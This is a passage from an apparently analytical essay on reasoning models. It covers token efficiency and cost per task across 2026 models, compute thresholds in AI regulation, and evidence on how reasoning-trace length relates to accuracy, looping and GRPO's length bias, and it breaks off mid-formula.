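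The cost of reaching a given score can fall because models write fewer tokens or because each token gets cheaper, and both happened in the autumn of 2026. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) rated the two models equal at max effort. Per task, Astra used 27,000 output tokens and cost $3.26, while Fable 5.1 used 78,000 and cost $7.63. The two models had the same prices for ordinary input and output tokens, and Astra's cached input was more expensive, so the saving came from using fewer tokens. OpenAI says it trained Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens.

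In November, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). This time, token prices could explain the whole saving. Sol's ordinary tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, and its cached input costs a tenth as much, assuming the discount that Artificial Analysis (2026) lists for the previous version, GPT-6.1 Sol. The 15% figure lies between these two price ratios, so Sol may have used about as many tokens as Astra. Sol's prices may be lower because it is a smaller model that needs less compute per token, or because OpenAI accepted a lower profit.

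Using fewer tokens may have drawbacks. On GDPval-AA, Astra took 24 turns per task and scored about 45 Elo points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 45 turns. GPT-6.2 Sol lost 14 points on a test of software questions because it left out key facts more often. Neither result proves that brevity lowered the score, but an average score can hide losses like these.

The cost of using the top models rose more clearly at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Earlier in the year, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a gain of only 5.7% for the doubled cost. The change from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is harder to measure because the index also changed. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task was 3.26 dollars on the old version of the index and 6.24 dollars on the new one. If Fable 5.1's cost had risen in proportion, it would have been about 14.60 dollars, so Fable 5.2 at the max setting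 was perhaps 1.8 times as expensive per task. This was despite token prices 20% lower, as listed by Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. At OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra then gained another 5 points with 20% lower token prices and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

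How fast the price of a fixed score falls is very uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model to reach each of several index scores and found that the price fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Weighting the estimates by precision raised the factor to 32,000, and leaving out one unusual threshold then lowered it to 27. Epoch AI estimated a factor of 5 to 10, based partly on the FrontierMath comparison. Ruiloba Portilla's calculation counts only output tokens, which leaves out most of what an agent processes. Prices are clearly falling, but none of these rates would be safe to extrapolate for several years.

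### What changes between releases

An effort setting changes a model's inference compute while its training stays fixed. Training compute is harder to isolate, because a new model usually also differs from the last in size, data and algorithms. OpenAI hasn't even disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra. If reports of a changed architecture are correct, the model may use fewer tokens partly because it does some computation inside the network that earlier models wrote out as text.

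This limits what Ruiloba Portilla could learn from released models about how training compute trades off against inference compute. He sorted models by estimated training compute and averaged the ten highest scores at each level of token use. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about $10^{24}$ operations needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while those trained with $10^{25}$ needed 111,300. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

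Compute falls by less than token use, because models trained with more compute are usually larger. If parameters grew with the square root of training compute, roughly in line with the Chinchilla law, each token would take 3.2 times as many operations, so a 14-fold reduction in tokens would be a 4.5-fold reduction in compute.

Even that saving may not be due to training compute. The models in the higher group could also have had better data, more RL or better algorithms, any of which could have reduced the tokens they needed. The flattening curves in his charts also don't show an inference ceiling for any one model, because they join the scores of different models at different levels of token use.

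Scores are no better a guide to how much RL a model received. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1 with roughly a sixth to a quarter of the RL compute. Nvidia had first trained it on R1's reasoning traces, so it benefited from the RL that DeepSeek had done. The two gpt-oss models are a better comparison than most because they share a developer and a release date, but they differ in size as well as training compute.

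### Answers without written steps

If training can put more of a calculation inside the network, a model should learn to directly solve problems it once had to work through. The Go program AlphaGo Zero did this with search, as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes. DeepMind started with a randomly initialized network and used it to guide a search through possible moves, which called the network thousands of times. The search chose better moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices, then used the improved network to guide the next search. At 25,000 games per round, AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games make about 1,160 rounds.

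By the end of training, the network could play at a professional level without search, with an Elo rating of 3,055. With search, its rating was 5,185. The gap of 2,130 points implies odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the network with search. Training had made search unnecessary for professional play, but search was still just as valuable for playing as well as possible.

The evidence from GPT-6 Astra is less direct. In Artificial Analysis' speed measurements, it starts its answer after about 3 seconds at low effort. It generates 49 tokens a second, so it can have written at most about 150 tokens of reasoning by then. At max effort, it starts after 200 seconds, which leaves time for about 9,000. Its score of 43 at low effort suggests that it can do a lot with little reasoning before it answers. But it still wrote 10.3 million tokens over the whole index, and an agent's actions and partial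 results can also serve as written steps, so the score doesn't measure what Astra could do without any.

These results suggest that the amount of text needed to complete a task depends on the model as well as the task. A better-trained model might answer in one pass where an older one needed a page of working. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that certain kinds of problem have a minimum, which more training of the same architecture can't remove. Above that minimum, a shorter trace from a newer model doesn't by itself mean that the reasoning was less careful.

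### Epoch AI's forecast for reinforcement learning

OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold from o1 to o3 in four months. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that such growth couldn't last long, because once RL used about as much compute as the largest training runs, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, around fourfold a year.

Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning (RL) took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. The largest training runs used more than $10^{26}$, about 170 times as much. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months while the largest runs grew fourfold a year, RL would catch up in about 8 to 15 months. Epoch AI expected RL to catch up by 2026, and thought progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards.

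For xAI, this had apparently happened by July 2025, with Grok 4. Other companies may have taken longer, since in February 2026 Ord still saw room for about another tenfold increase. For the models released later in 2026, scores, tokens and prices don't reveal the RL compute, so they can't show whether its growth has slowed to fourfold a year.

The scores show little sign of slower progress. OpenAI's best model gained 6 points with GPT-6 Astra and another 5 with GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later, though the two gains were measured on different versions of the index. This doesn't refute the forecast about compute, because Epoch AI had said that better data and algorithms might keep reasoning models improving quickly after compute growth slowed.

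### Ord's forecast for the cost of agents

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. This horizon has grown exponentially. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether the cost of these tasks has grown even faster. He notes that over seven years models became about 4,000 times larger and wrote about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, though developers also made them far more efficient.

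Whether agents can replace paid work depends on their cost per hour of human work replaced. Suppose an agent can do a one-hour task for 10 dollars, and the length of task it can manage triples every year. If the cost of its longest task also triples every year, the agent still costs 10 dollars an hour. If that cost grows ninefold a year instead, after three years the agent can do a 27-hour task for 7,290 dollars, or 270 dollars an hour. Its time horizon is the same in both cases, because time horizon doesn't measure cost.

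Ord acknowledged to Tremlett and other forum users that his evidence for the second case was weak, because METR's data were limited and the trend was noisy. A later analysis of spending on METR's tasks reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost at each new model's horizon had not risen, and that horizons still doubled about every three months when spending on each task was capped at 1/32 of the human cost. This is stronger evidence than Ord's because capping spending directly tests whether progress depends on unaffordable runs.

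The 2026 prices partly fit both views. Fable 5.2's 26.54 dollars per task supports Ord's concern that the best performance is becoming more expensive. But GPT-6.2 Sol matched September's GPT-6 Astra at 15% of the cost within eleven weeks, so a user willing to wait a few months would avoid most of the increase. Ord's forecast is about cost per hour of human work, which neither figure measures.

Reliability affects the cost too. In the same discussion, Ord used a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a 70-minute task then has a 99% chance of finishing a one-minute task, since $0.5^{1/70} \approx 0.99$. If the long task costs 100 dollars, the short one costs about 1.43 dollars. Ord added that later work by Gus Hamilton shows fairly convincingly that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. By Ord's account,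 Hamilton's estimates of 99% horizons differ from METR's by a factor of 20, which leaves little basis for predicting the cost of reliable agents.

### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. In October 2025, Ord listed the EU AI Act, with a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, and California's SB 53, with $10^{26}$. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed much stricter limits as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and post-training runs above $10^{23}$. Ruiloba Portilla did his analysis on a fellowship with that team.

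Ord objects that inference can raise a model's abilities after training has finished. A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations might perform like one trained with $10^{27}$ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. Ruiloba Portilla considers this less of a threat, but his exchange rate is almost the same. At 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, a thousandfold increase in training is equivalent to about 4,000 to 16,000 times as much inference.

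They disagree about whether the exchange rate holds over so wide a range. Ruiloba Portilla argues that gains level off before the end of that range, so only more training can produce the strongest models. Ord accepts that current methods often plateau, but points out that companies are getting better at delaying the plateau. Wu and colleagues' summary method supports Ord, since it let an existing model make use of far more tokens without new training. A plateau in today's test results is therefore weak evidence that nobody will find a way past it.

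The total cost of inference also depends on the number of tasks. If an ordinary query costs one cent, a query that uses 10,000 times as much inference costs $100. A million such queries would cost a company $100 million, but someone who wanted help with a weapon might need only a few. Training thresholds are therefore more likely to miss a model that is dangerous even when used only a few times than one that could transform an industry.

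A rule that counts only the compute used to train a model also leaves out the compute behind any other model whose outputs it was trained on. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was trained on reasoning traces generated by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Epoch AI estimated that the Microsoft model's RL stage took less than $10^{20}$ operations, under a thousandth of MIRI's proposed limit on post-training. Falling inference prices make such traces cheaper to produce. In principle, a developer could repeat the AlphaGo Zero process with language models, using extra inference to improve a model's answers and then training the next model on them. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for this were in place, but found no direct evidence that companies were doing it.

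There is still a good case for keeping the thresholds. A regulator can apply one before anyone has tested the model, and it doesn't affect most developers. The models with the most training compute can use extra inference too, so they are still likely to be the most capable. Both Ord and Ruiloba Portilla would keep training compute as a criterion and adjust the rules around it. That seems right if regulators only use the threshold to choose which models to examine, but much less so if models below it are exempt from any examination.

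Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps $10^{24}$ operations, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. This would catch more of the relevant models, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training count. He also suggests testing models with large inference budgets and regulating them based on what they can do. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model based on its capabilities, and the EU's code of practice requires developers to take inference compute into account. SB 53 doesn't allow a capability threshold. The EU law's threshold leads to oversight only once a company puts the model on the European market, so a more capable model that a company uses only internally could escape oversight.

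## Correlations between reasoning length and correct answers

Outsiders can often count the tokens in a trace even when they can't read it, so a link between length and accuracy would be useful to them. The simplest way to look for one is to record how long models' traces are and how often the answers are right. Researchers can do this in three ways, and the results can point in opposite directions:

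- Between models: do models that write more get more answers right?
- Between questions: does one model do better on the questions where it writes more?
- Between attempts: when one model answers the same question several times, are its longer attempts right more often?

In comparisons between models, longer reasoning traces can go with higher accuracy. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gave 500 competition maths problems to eight models, counting a model as two if it was tested with reasoning both on and off. The four that wrote reasoning traces got about 95% to 96% right, and the four that didn't got 84% to 90%.

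Among models that write reasoning traces, trace length is a poor predictor of accuracy. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly five times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME 2025, with about the same accuracy. On *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand AI research papers, QwQ-32B had the longest traces and the lowest accuracy. GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 with far fewer tokens. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of length because the models also differ in other ways.

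### How difficulty alone can produce a correlation

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It uses about 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% right. It uses about 8,000 on each hard question and gets 40% right. Within each group, longer and shorter traces are correct equally often, so length has no effect on accuracy.

| | Tokens per answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
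| Easy questions | 1,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Hard questions | 8,000 | 40 | 60 |

The 130 right answers average about 3,150 tokens, and the 70 wrong ones average 7,000. Across all 200 answers, the correlation between length and correctness is −0.52, which is strong for such studies. But halving the traces on the hard questions would not improve accuracy, because difficulty causes both the length and the errors.

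The correlation between reasoning length and correctness can be negative even when longer reasoning helps. Suppose a model gets 88% of easy questions right with 800 tokens and 92% with 1,200, and 30% of hard questions right with 6,000 tokens and 50% with 10,000. Longer reasoning improves accuracy on both kinds of question, but if the four cases are equally common, the overall correlation is −0.43.

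Real data contain this kind of confounding. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), models wrote more on harder maths problems, and their wrong answers had longer traces than their right ones. *MolecularIQ* (2026) found that failed responses were also longer than successful ones in the ten best models on a chemistry benchmark, and suggested that models write more when they are struggling. The failed questions may also have been harder. *ThinknCheck* (2026) found the best accuracy at middling lengths, and notes that question difficulty may likewise explain its results. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), a correlation of −0.25 between length and correctness fell to about zero once the researchers compared traces that followed the same plan.

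The correlation between reasoning length and accuracy isn't always negative. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) sorted each model's answers into quarters by trace length. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 in the quarter with the shortest traces and 0.58 in the one with the longest. Most of the other models also did slightly better with longer traces, but the correlation was statistically significant for only two, and weak for both. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that accuracy fell as reasoning got longer for some models and stayed nearly flat for others.

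### Repeated attempts at the same question

Comparing several attempts at the same question removes the effect of differences in difficulty between questions. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, made this comparison with two models of 1.5 billion parameters: R1-Distill, one of DeepSeek's distilled models, and DeepScaleR, which is R1-Distill with further RL. Each model answered every question ten times. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and the harder MATH.

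Su and colleagues first compared right and wrong answers across all the questions, which leaves difficulty in:

| Model and test | Tokens, right answers | Tokens, wrong answers | Correlation of length with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, GSM8K | 667 | 842 | −0.16 |
| R1-Distill, MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 | −0.72 |
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 | −0.53 |
| DeepScaleR, MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 | −0.68 |

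They then ranked the ten attempts at each question from shortest to longest and calculated the accuracy at each rank. Every question contributes one attempt to every rank, so hard questions can't be overrepresented among the longer attempts. Accuracy still tended to fall towards the longest attempts. DeepScaleR did best on MATH with its shortest attempt and on GSM8K with its second shortest. R1-Distill did best on MATH with its second shortest attempt and on GSM8K with its fourth shortest. In all four cases, the shortest attempt was right on more than 60% of questions.

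A limit of about 8,000 tokens probably exaggerates these results. An attempt that reaches the limit before answering counts as both very long and wrong. If two-thirds of DeepScaleR's wrong attempts on MATH had reached the limit, and the rest had been no longer than its right ones, the limit alone would explain the gap in the table. Su and colleagues acknowledge that some of the longest attempts may have failed this way. The limit matters much less for R1-Distill on GSM8K, where the gap is also the smallest.

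Other studies also found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right answers to the same question. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten attempts at each of 150 maths problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. Wrong attempts were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one distilled DeepSeek model and 5,910 for another. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* cites a study of AIME 2025 in which longer responses were more likely to be wrong on 72% of the problems with both right and wrong answers. It also cites a test with QwQ-32B in which choosing the shortest of several responses beat choosing at random by only 2 percentage points, though it used 31% fewer tokens.

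The relationship between length and accuracy depends on how hard the question is for the model. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the length of each attempt with the lengths of right answers to the same question. On questions the model sometimes got right, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a right answer, and fell for much shorter or much longer attempts. Accuracy varied little with length on easy questions, which the model nearly always got right, and on the hardest ones, which it nearly always got wrong.

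Even among attempts at the same question, the longer trace may not be the cause of the error. Su and colleagues conjecture that a model which has already reached the right answer risks spoiling it by continuing. Ranking the ten attempts by length can't test this, because they are separate attempts and the longest isn't a continuation of a shorter one. *Re²* (2026) offers a different explanation. Its researchers took 128 attempts at each problem and read examples of different lengths. In the long attempts, the model had typically made a serious mistake early on, such as choosing the wrong approach, and rarely recovered however much it wrote. The early mistake would then cause both the wrong answer and the length.

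### Length as an estimate of confidence

A correlation can be useful without being causal. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users could use length to judge which answers to trust. It measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a shorter trace than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. In the made-up example with easy and hard questions, length scores 0.77 even though it has no effect on correctness.

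The alternative was to ask the model how confident it was, either in words or as a number. Across six reasoning models and ten sets of questions, length scored within 0.02 to 0.03 of stated confidence on average. Using length requires no change to the prompt. The two signals overlapped only partly, so adding them worked better than using either alone. For the four larger models, the sum was the best of the three methods in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set.

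All six models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with extra reasoning training, so Devic and colleagues could compare them with the base models. Before that training, length was a weak signal of whether an answer was correct. By Althoubi's account of their results, its AUROC was 0.56 to 0.60 for the base models and 0.62 to 0.79 for the reasoning models. Devic and colleagues concluded that reasoning training fundamentally changes how length relates to accuracy, and they examined three possible explanations.

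One possible explanation was difficulty. They tested this with about 10,000 maths questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Among questions with the same rating, length still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. This control is fairly weak because GPT-4o's rating may not match what the tested model finds hard, so each level could still contain a mixture like the one in the worked example.

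They also considered the RL algorithm GRPO, which divides the reward or penalty for each attempt by its length, so it penalizes a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens a tenth as much per token as one of 1,000. This could teach a model to write more when it is going to be wrong. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model without that division, the AUROC of length still rose, from 0.56 to 0.59, about the same as with ordinary GRPO. Stated confidence became less informative under both methods.

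They favour an explanation based on words such as "maybe" and "wait", which tend to appear where the model could easily have continued differently. For one model, counting the 50 most uncertain tokens of this kind gave an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.73 for length. But these counts correlate strongly with length, so they may add little information. Althoubi counted hedging words in Qwen3-8B's traces and got an AUROC of 0.81 on the maths problems. After he removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

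#### Whether reasoning training is necessary

Althoubi predicted that length would be a stronger signal in reasoning models but found no such difference. On the 500 maths problems, the average AUROC was 0.87 for models that wrote reasoning traces and 0.88 for those that didn't. Google's Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest score, 0.93.

He attributes the disagreement with Devic and colleagues to the kind of question each used. They mostly used knowledge and multiple-choice questions, to which a model without reasoning training gives answers of similar length. His open-ended maths problems varied much more in how much working they needed, even for models that hadn't learned to reason at length. Multiple choice also makes any signal look worse, because a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and its output doesn't show which correct answers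 were guesses. In his own data, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended maths and from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple choice. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it also suggests that much of the signal comes from differences in difficulty.

How well length predicted correct answers depended on the kind of question. In all eight of Althoubi's models, its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on four other tests than on the 500 maths problems, and in most models it fell the most of any signal he measured. *SELFDOUBT* also describes both length and stated confidence as inconsistent across models. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but that the two groups overlapped too much to tell from length alone whether a single answer was right.

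Althoubi also tested whether signals like these could improve majority voting by giving more weight to more confident attempts. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test beat an ordinary vote by a statistically significant margin. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the ordinary vote 98.5% of the time.

### Whether length tracks difficulty

A user could treat length as a measure of difficulty if models always wrote more on harder problems. Su and colleagues tested this with two models, counting a question as easy for a model if it always got the question right. On MATH, DeepScaleR used an average of 1,691 tokens on questions that were easy for both models and 2,833 on questions that were easy only for itself. It therefore wrote more on questions that were somewhat harder but still within its ability.

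This relationship did not hold on questions that a model couldn't reliably solve. DeepScaleR used fewer tokens on the MATH questions that were too hard for both models (5,846) than on those that were too hard only for R1-Distill (6,646). R1-Distill showed the opposite pattern, using more tokens on the questions that were too hard for both models than on those that were too hard only for DeepScaleR. The token limit may have hidden some of the differences, since it caps the longest traces.

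In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used a task whose difficulty they could calculate exactly. They trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training data contained 500,000 mazes, each with a path and a trace of the operations that A\*, a standard search algorithm, used to find it. They measured a maze's difficulty by the number of operations in its trace. A model that had learned the procedure should write traces about as long as A\*'s.

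The model solved 80% of new mazes made by the same generator as its training mazes, and on these its trace lengths roughly followed A\*'s. On mazes from a generator with a different structure, the relationship disappeared. Given 100 grids with no walls, the model found a valid path in only five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, not on how much computation it needs, but this is too strong a conclusion for reasoning models in general. Their model was small and was trained only to imitate search records, without RL. It also failed almost completely on the empty grids, and the length of a failed trace is weak evidence of how a working method adapts to difficulty. Larger models sometimes adapt. In tests by Devic and colleagues, correct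 answers grew longer as the difficulty rating rose, and Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 used more tokens on larger problems.

The maze experiment shows that trace length can track difficulty on familiar problems but not on unfamiliar ones. A long trace might then indicate only that the problem is unfamiliar to the model. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found a similar mismatch in existing reasoning models, where many questions that drew long traces could be answered by several models with little or no written reasoning.

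### Repetition in very long traces

Some traces are long because the model has stopped making progress and is repeating itself. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, measured this repetition in models reasoning in up to 60 languages. They split each trace into overlapping sequences of four consecutive items and calculated what share of the sequences repeated an earlier one. For example, a four-word phrase written three times in a row contains nine such sequences, and five of them are repeats, so it scores 0.56.

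Across models, longer average reasoning traces went with higher repetition scores. The most extreme case was Qwen3.5-4B when the researchers wrote the opening of its trace to make it reason in the language of the question. Its repetition score on a test of following instructions was above 0.6, and many of the traces the researchers read were stuck in loops. Any text repeats itself more as it grows, so they averaged the scores over stretches of 1,024 tokens, and the connection with length remained. Their own model, trained to reason in 45 languages, generally wrote far less and repeated itself less, but still used more tokens on competition mathematics.

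Loops are also common when models write computer programs. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven small open models up to 32,000 tokens per task. Of the attempts that ran out of tokens before finishing the reasoning trace, 94% contained a loop. Larger Qwen models ran out less often than smaller ones. The study always took the most probable next token. Models loop more when they sample with little or no randomness, so the 94% figure may be lower in ordinary use.

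Looping may start when a model can't find the next useful step. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) examined a distilled model that kept deriving the same wrong condition. Given the same text to continue, the larger model it was distilled from was much more likely to correct the mistake and move on.

A training experiment suggests that many looping attempts would have failed anyway. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on translated traces so that it would reason in the user's language. The share of non-English responses that never finished rose from 4.7% to 21.1%, mostly because of loops. RL then cut that share to 0.5%, but the share that were finished, correct and in the right language stayed almost the same (60.2% before RL, 60.0% after). If looping had often ruined otherwise successful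 attempts, removing it should have raised the second share. RL also changed other things in the model, so this isn't conclusive.

### Long traces and inconsistent answers

A model can fail by giving the same wrong answer every time or by giving different answers on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied which kind of failure goes with long reasoning. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems are more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently or to fail unpredictably. They split a model's error into two parts:

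$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The study measures incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. The error of a model that always picks the same wrong option is all bias, while the error of one that picks a different option each time is mostly variance. The measurements usually used at least 30 attempts per question with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models.

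The models were more incoherent on questions where they wrote longer traces. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each GPQA question at their median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split attempts by number of actions. On these tests, an unusually long attempt was therefore a sign of unstable answers more than of wrong ones. This differs from the results for small models on school mathematics.

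By contrast, giving the models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So longer traces went with less consistent answers when the length varied by itself, but usually with slightly more consistent ones when the user asked for more reasoning. Even if a model's naturally long traces are its least reliable, a user can't predict from this how a higher effort setting will affect its answers.

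Althoubi compared wrong answers with reasoning switched on and off, and found that two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with it on. For Qwen3-8B on the 500 maths problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. Switching reasoning on can make a model's errors more alike even if the longer traces it then writes are less consistent than the shorter ones.

### What a user can infer from a long trace

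In the worked example, a user who sees an 8,000-token trace and knows nothing else about the question should lower their estimate of the chance that the answer is right from 65% to 40%. The length is useful evidence even though it caused none of the errors. Similarly, the patients who stay in hospital longest are often the most likely to die because they are the sickest, and sending them home early wouldn't save them. In the worked example, a user who already knows that the question is hard learns nothing more from the length.

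It is safest to compare the length of a reasoning trace with the same model's usual length on similar questions. A trace several times longer than usual is a good reason to check the answer but not to discard it. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) discarded all AIME 2024 responses longer than 12,000 words, which raised the accuracy of the rest from 73.2% to 80.6%. This removed 30% of the responses, but the figures imply that about 56% of those were right. A stricter limit of 8,000 words lowered accuracy to 71.9%, less than with no limit. By contrast, *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that when a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model answered hard problems, 88% of responses under 2,000 tokens were right, compared with only 0.6% of those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. A length limit that works for one model may therefore be useless for another.

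Asking the model the same question several times and comparing its answers is often a better check. In Althoubi's tests with reasoning switched on, agreement among eight attempts had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on the 500 maths problems and 0.81 to 0.83 on the other tests. This takes eight times as much compute, and it can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

Length directly causes failure when a reasoning trace uses up the token limit before the model answers. Twist and colleagues found that in such cases, switching reasoning off could work about as well as leaving it on, because the model then always produced some code. On harder programming tasks, the stronger models still did better with reasoning.

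## Experiments that set how long a model reasons

Researchers have to set the length of reasoning themselves to find out what would happen if a model wrote more or less on the same question, because correlations can't show this. They can train models to write different amounts, make a model stop early or continue, or request a larger reasoning budget. Interpreting the results requires some understanding of why traces grow when nobody sets their length.

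### Why traces grow during reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that RL raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its responses also kept getting longer during training. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in training, when the model began to reconsider what it had written. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases like "wait" often mark this behaviour. Many people concluded that the model was learning to reason for longer because longer reasoning worked better.

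Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave two reasons to doubt this. One is that the behaviour was partly there before RL. They gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, and found that it already wrote words like "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero did this more often, but its self-reflection didn't necessarily come with higher accuracy.

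The other reason is a flaw in DeepSeek's RL algorithm, GRPO, which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$ and has $|o_i|$ tokens, the weight on each of its tokens is

$$\frac{1}{|o_i|} \cdot \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

A positive weight makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The second fraction is then about +1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. Dividing by length gives these weights, in thousandths:

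| | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +3.5 | +0.9 |
| Wrong | −1.2 | −0.3 |

Training therefore favours short right answers over long right ones, but it penalises long wrong answers less than short wrong ones. On hard questions, where most attempts are wrong, this can make responses longer even if the extra text is useless.

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the response's length. Responses grew under both, so the flaw doesn't explain all of the growth. But under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this later growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues also checked five open-source implementations of another algorithm, PPO, and found that all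 five divided by length, so other groups that reproduced DeepSeek's result may have reproduced the flaw too.

Two other studies support this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect attempts produced longer responses than training on correct ones alone. In *R$^2$PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened incorrect answers from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at about 212, though the test had only 100 questions.

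Longer traces sometimes come with better performance. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 16,000. Within 500 steps, the model's average response grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. The higher limit probably helped, since the improvement came so soon after the change.

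In other cases, responses grew longer without any benefit. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that most of the models it trained became more accurate and wrote longer responses, but one Mistral model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) rewarded length directly, which made responses much longer but left accuracy about the same.

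RL can also make traces shorter. The survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025) cites experiments in which RL didn't reliably lengthen reasoning, and Meta's Muse Spark solved problems with fewer tokens during part of its training. Growth in length during RL is therefore weak evidence that a model is getting better at reasoning. Length also depends on the loss formula, the token limit and how much the model wrote to begin with, not only on whether longer reasoning helps.

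### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, offer a simple explanation of why there might be a best length. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but it also creates more opportunities for a mistake. Their model describes a sum with $T$ additions, which a language model works through in $N$ equal steps:

$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1 - \frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1 - \frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

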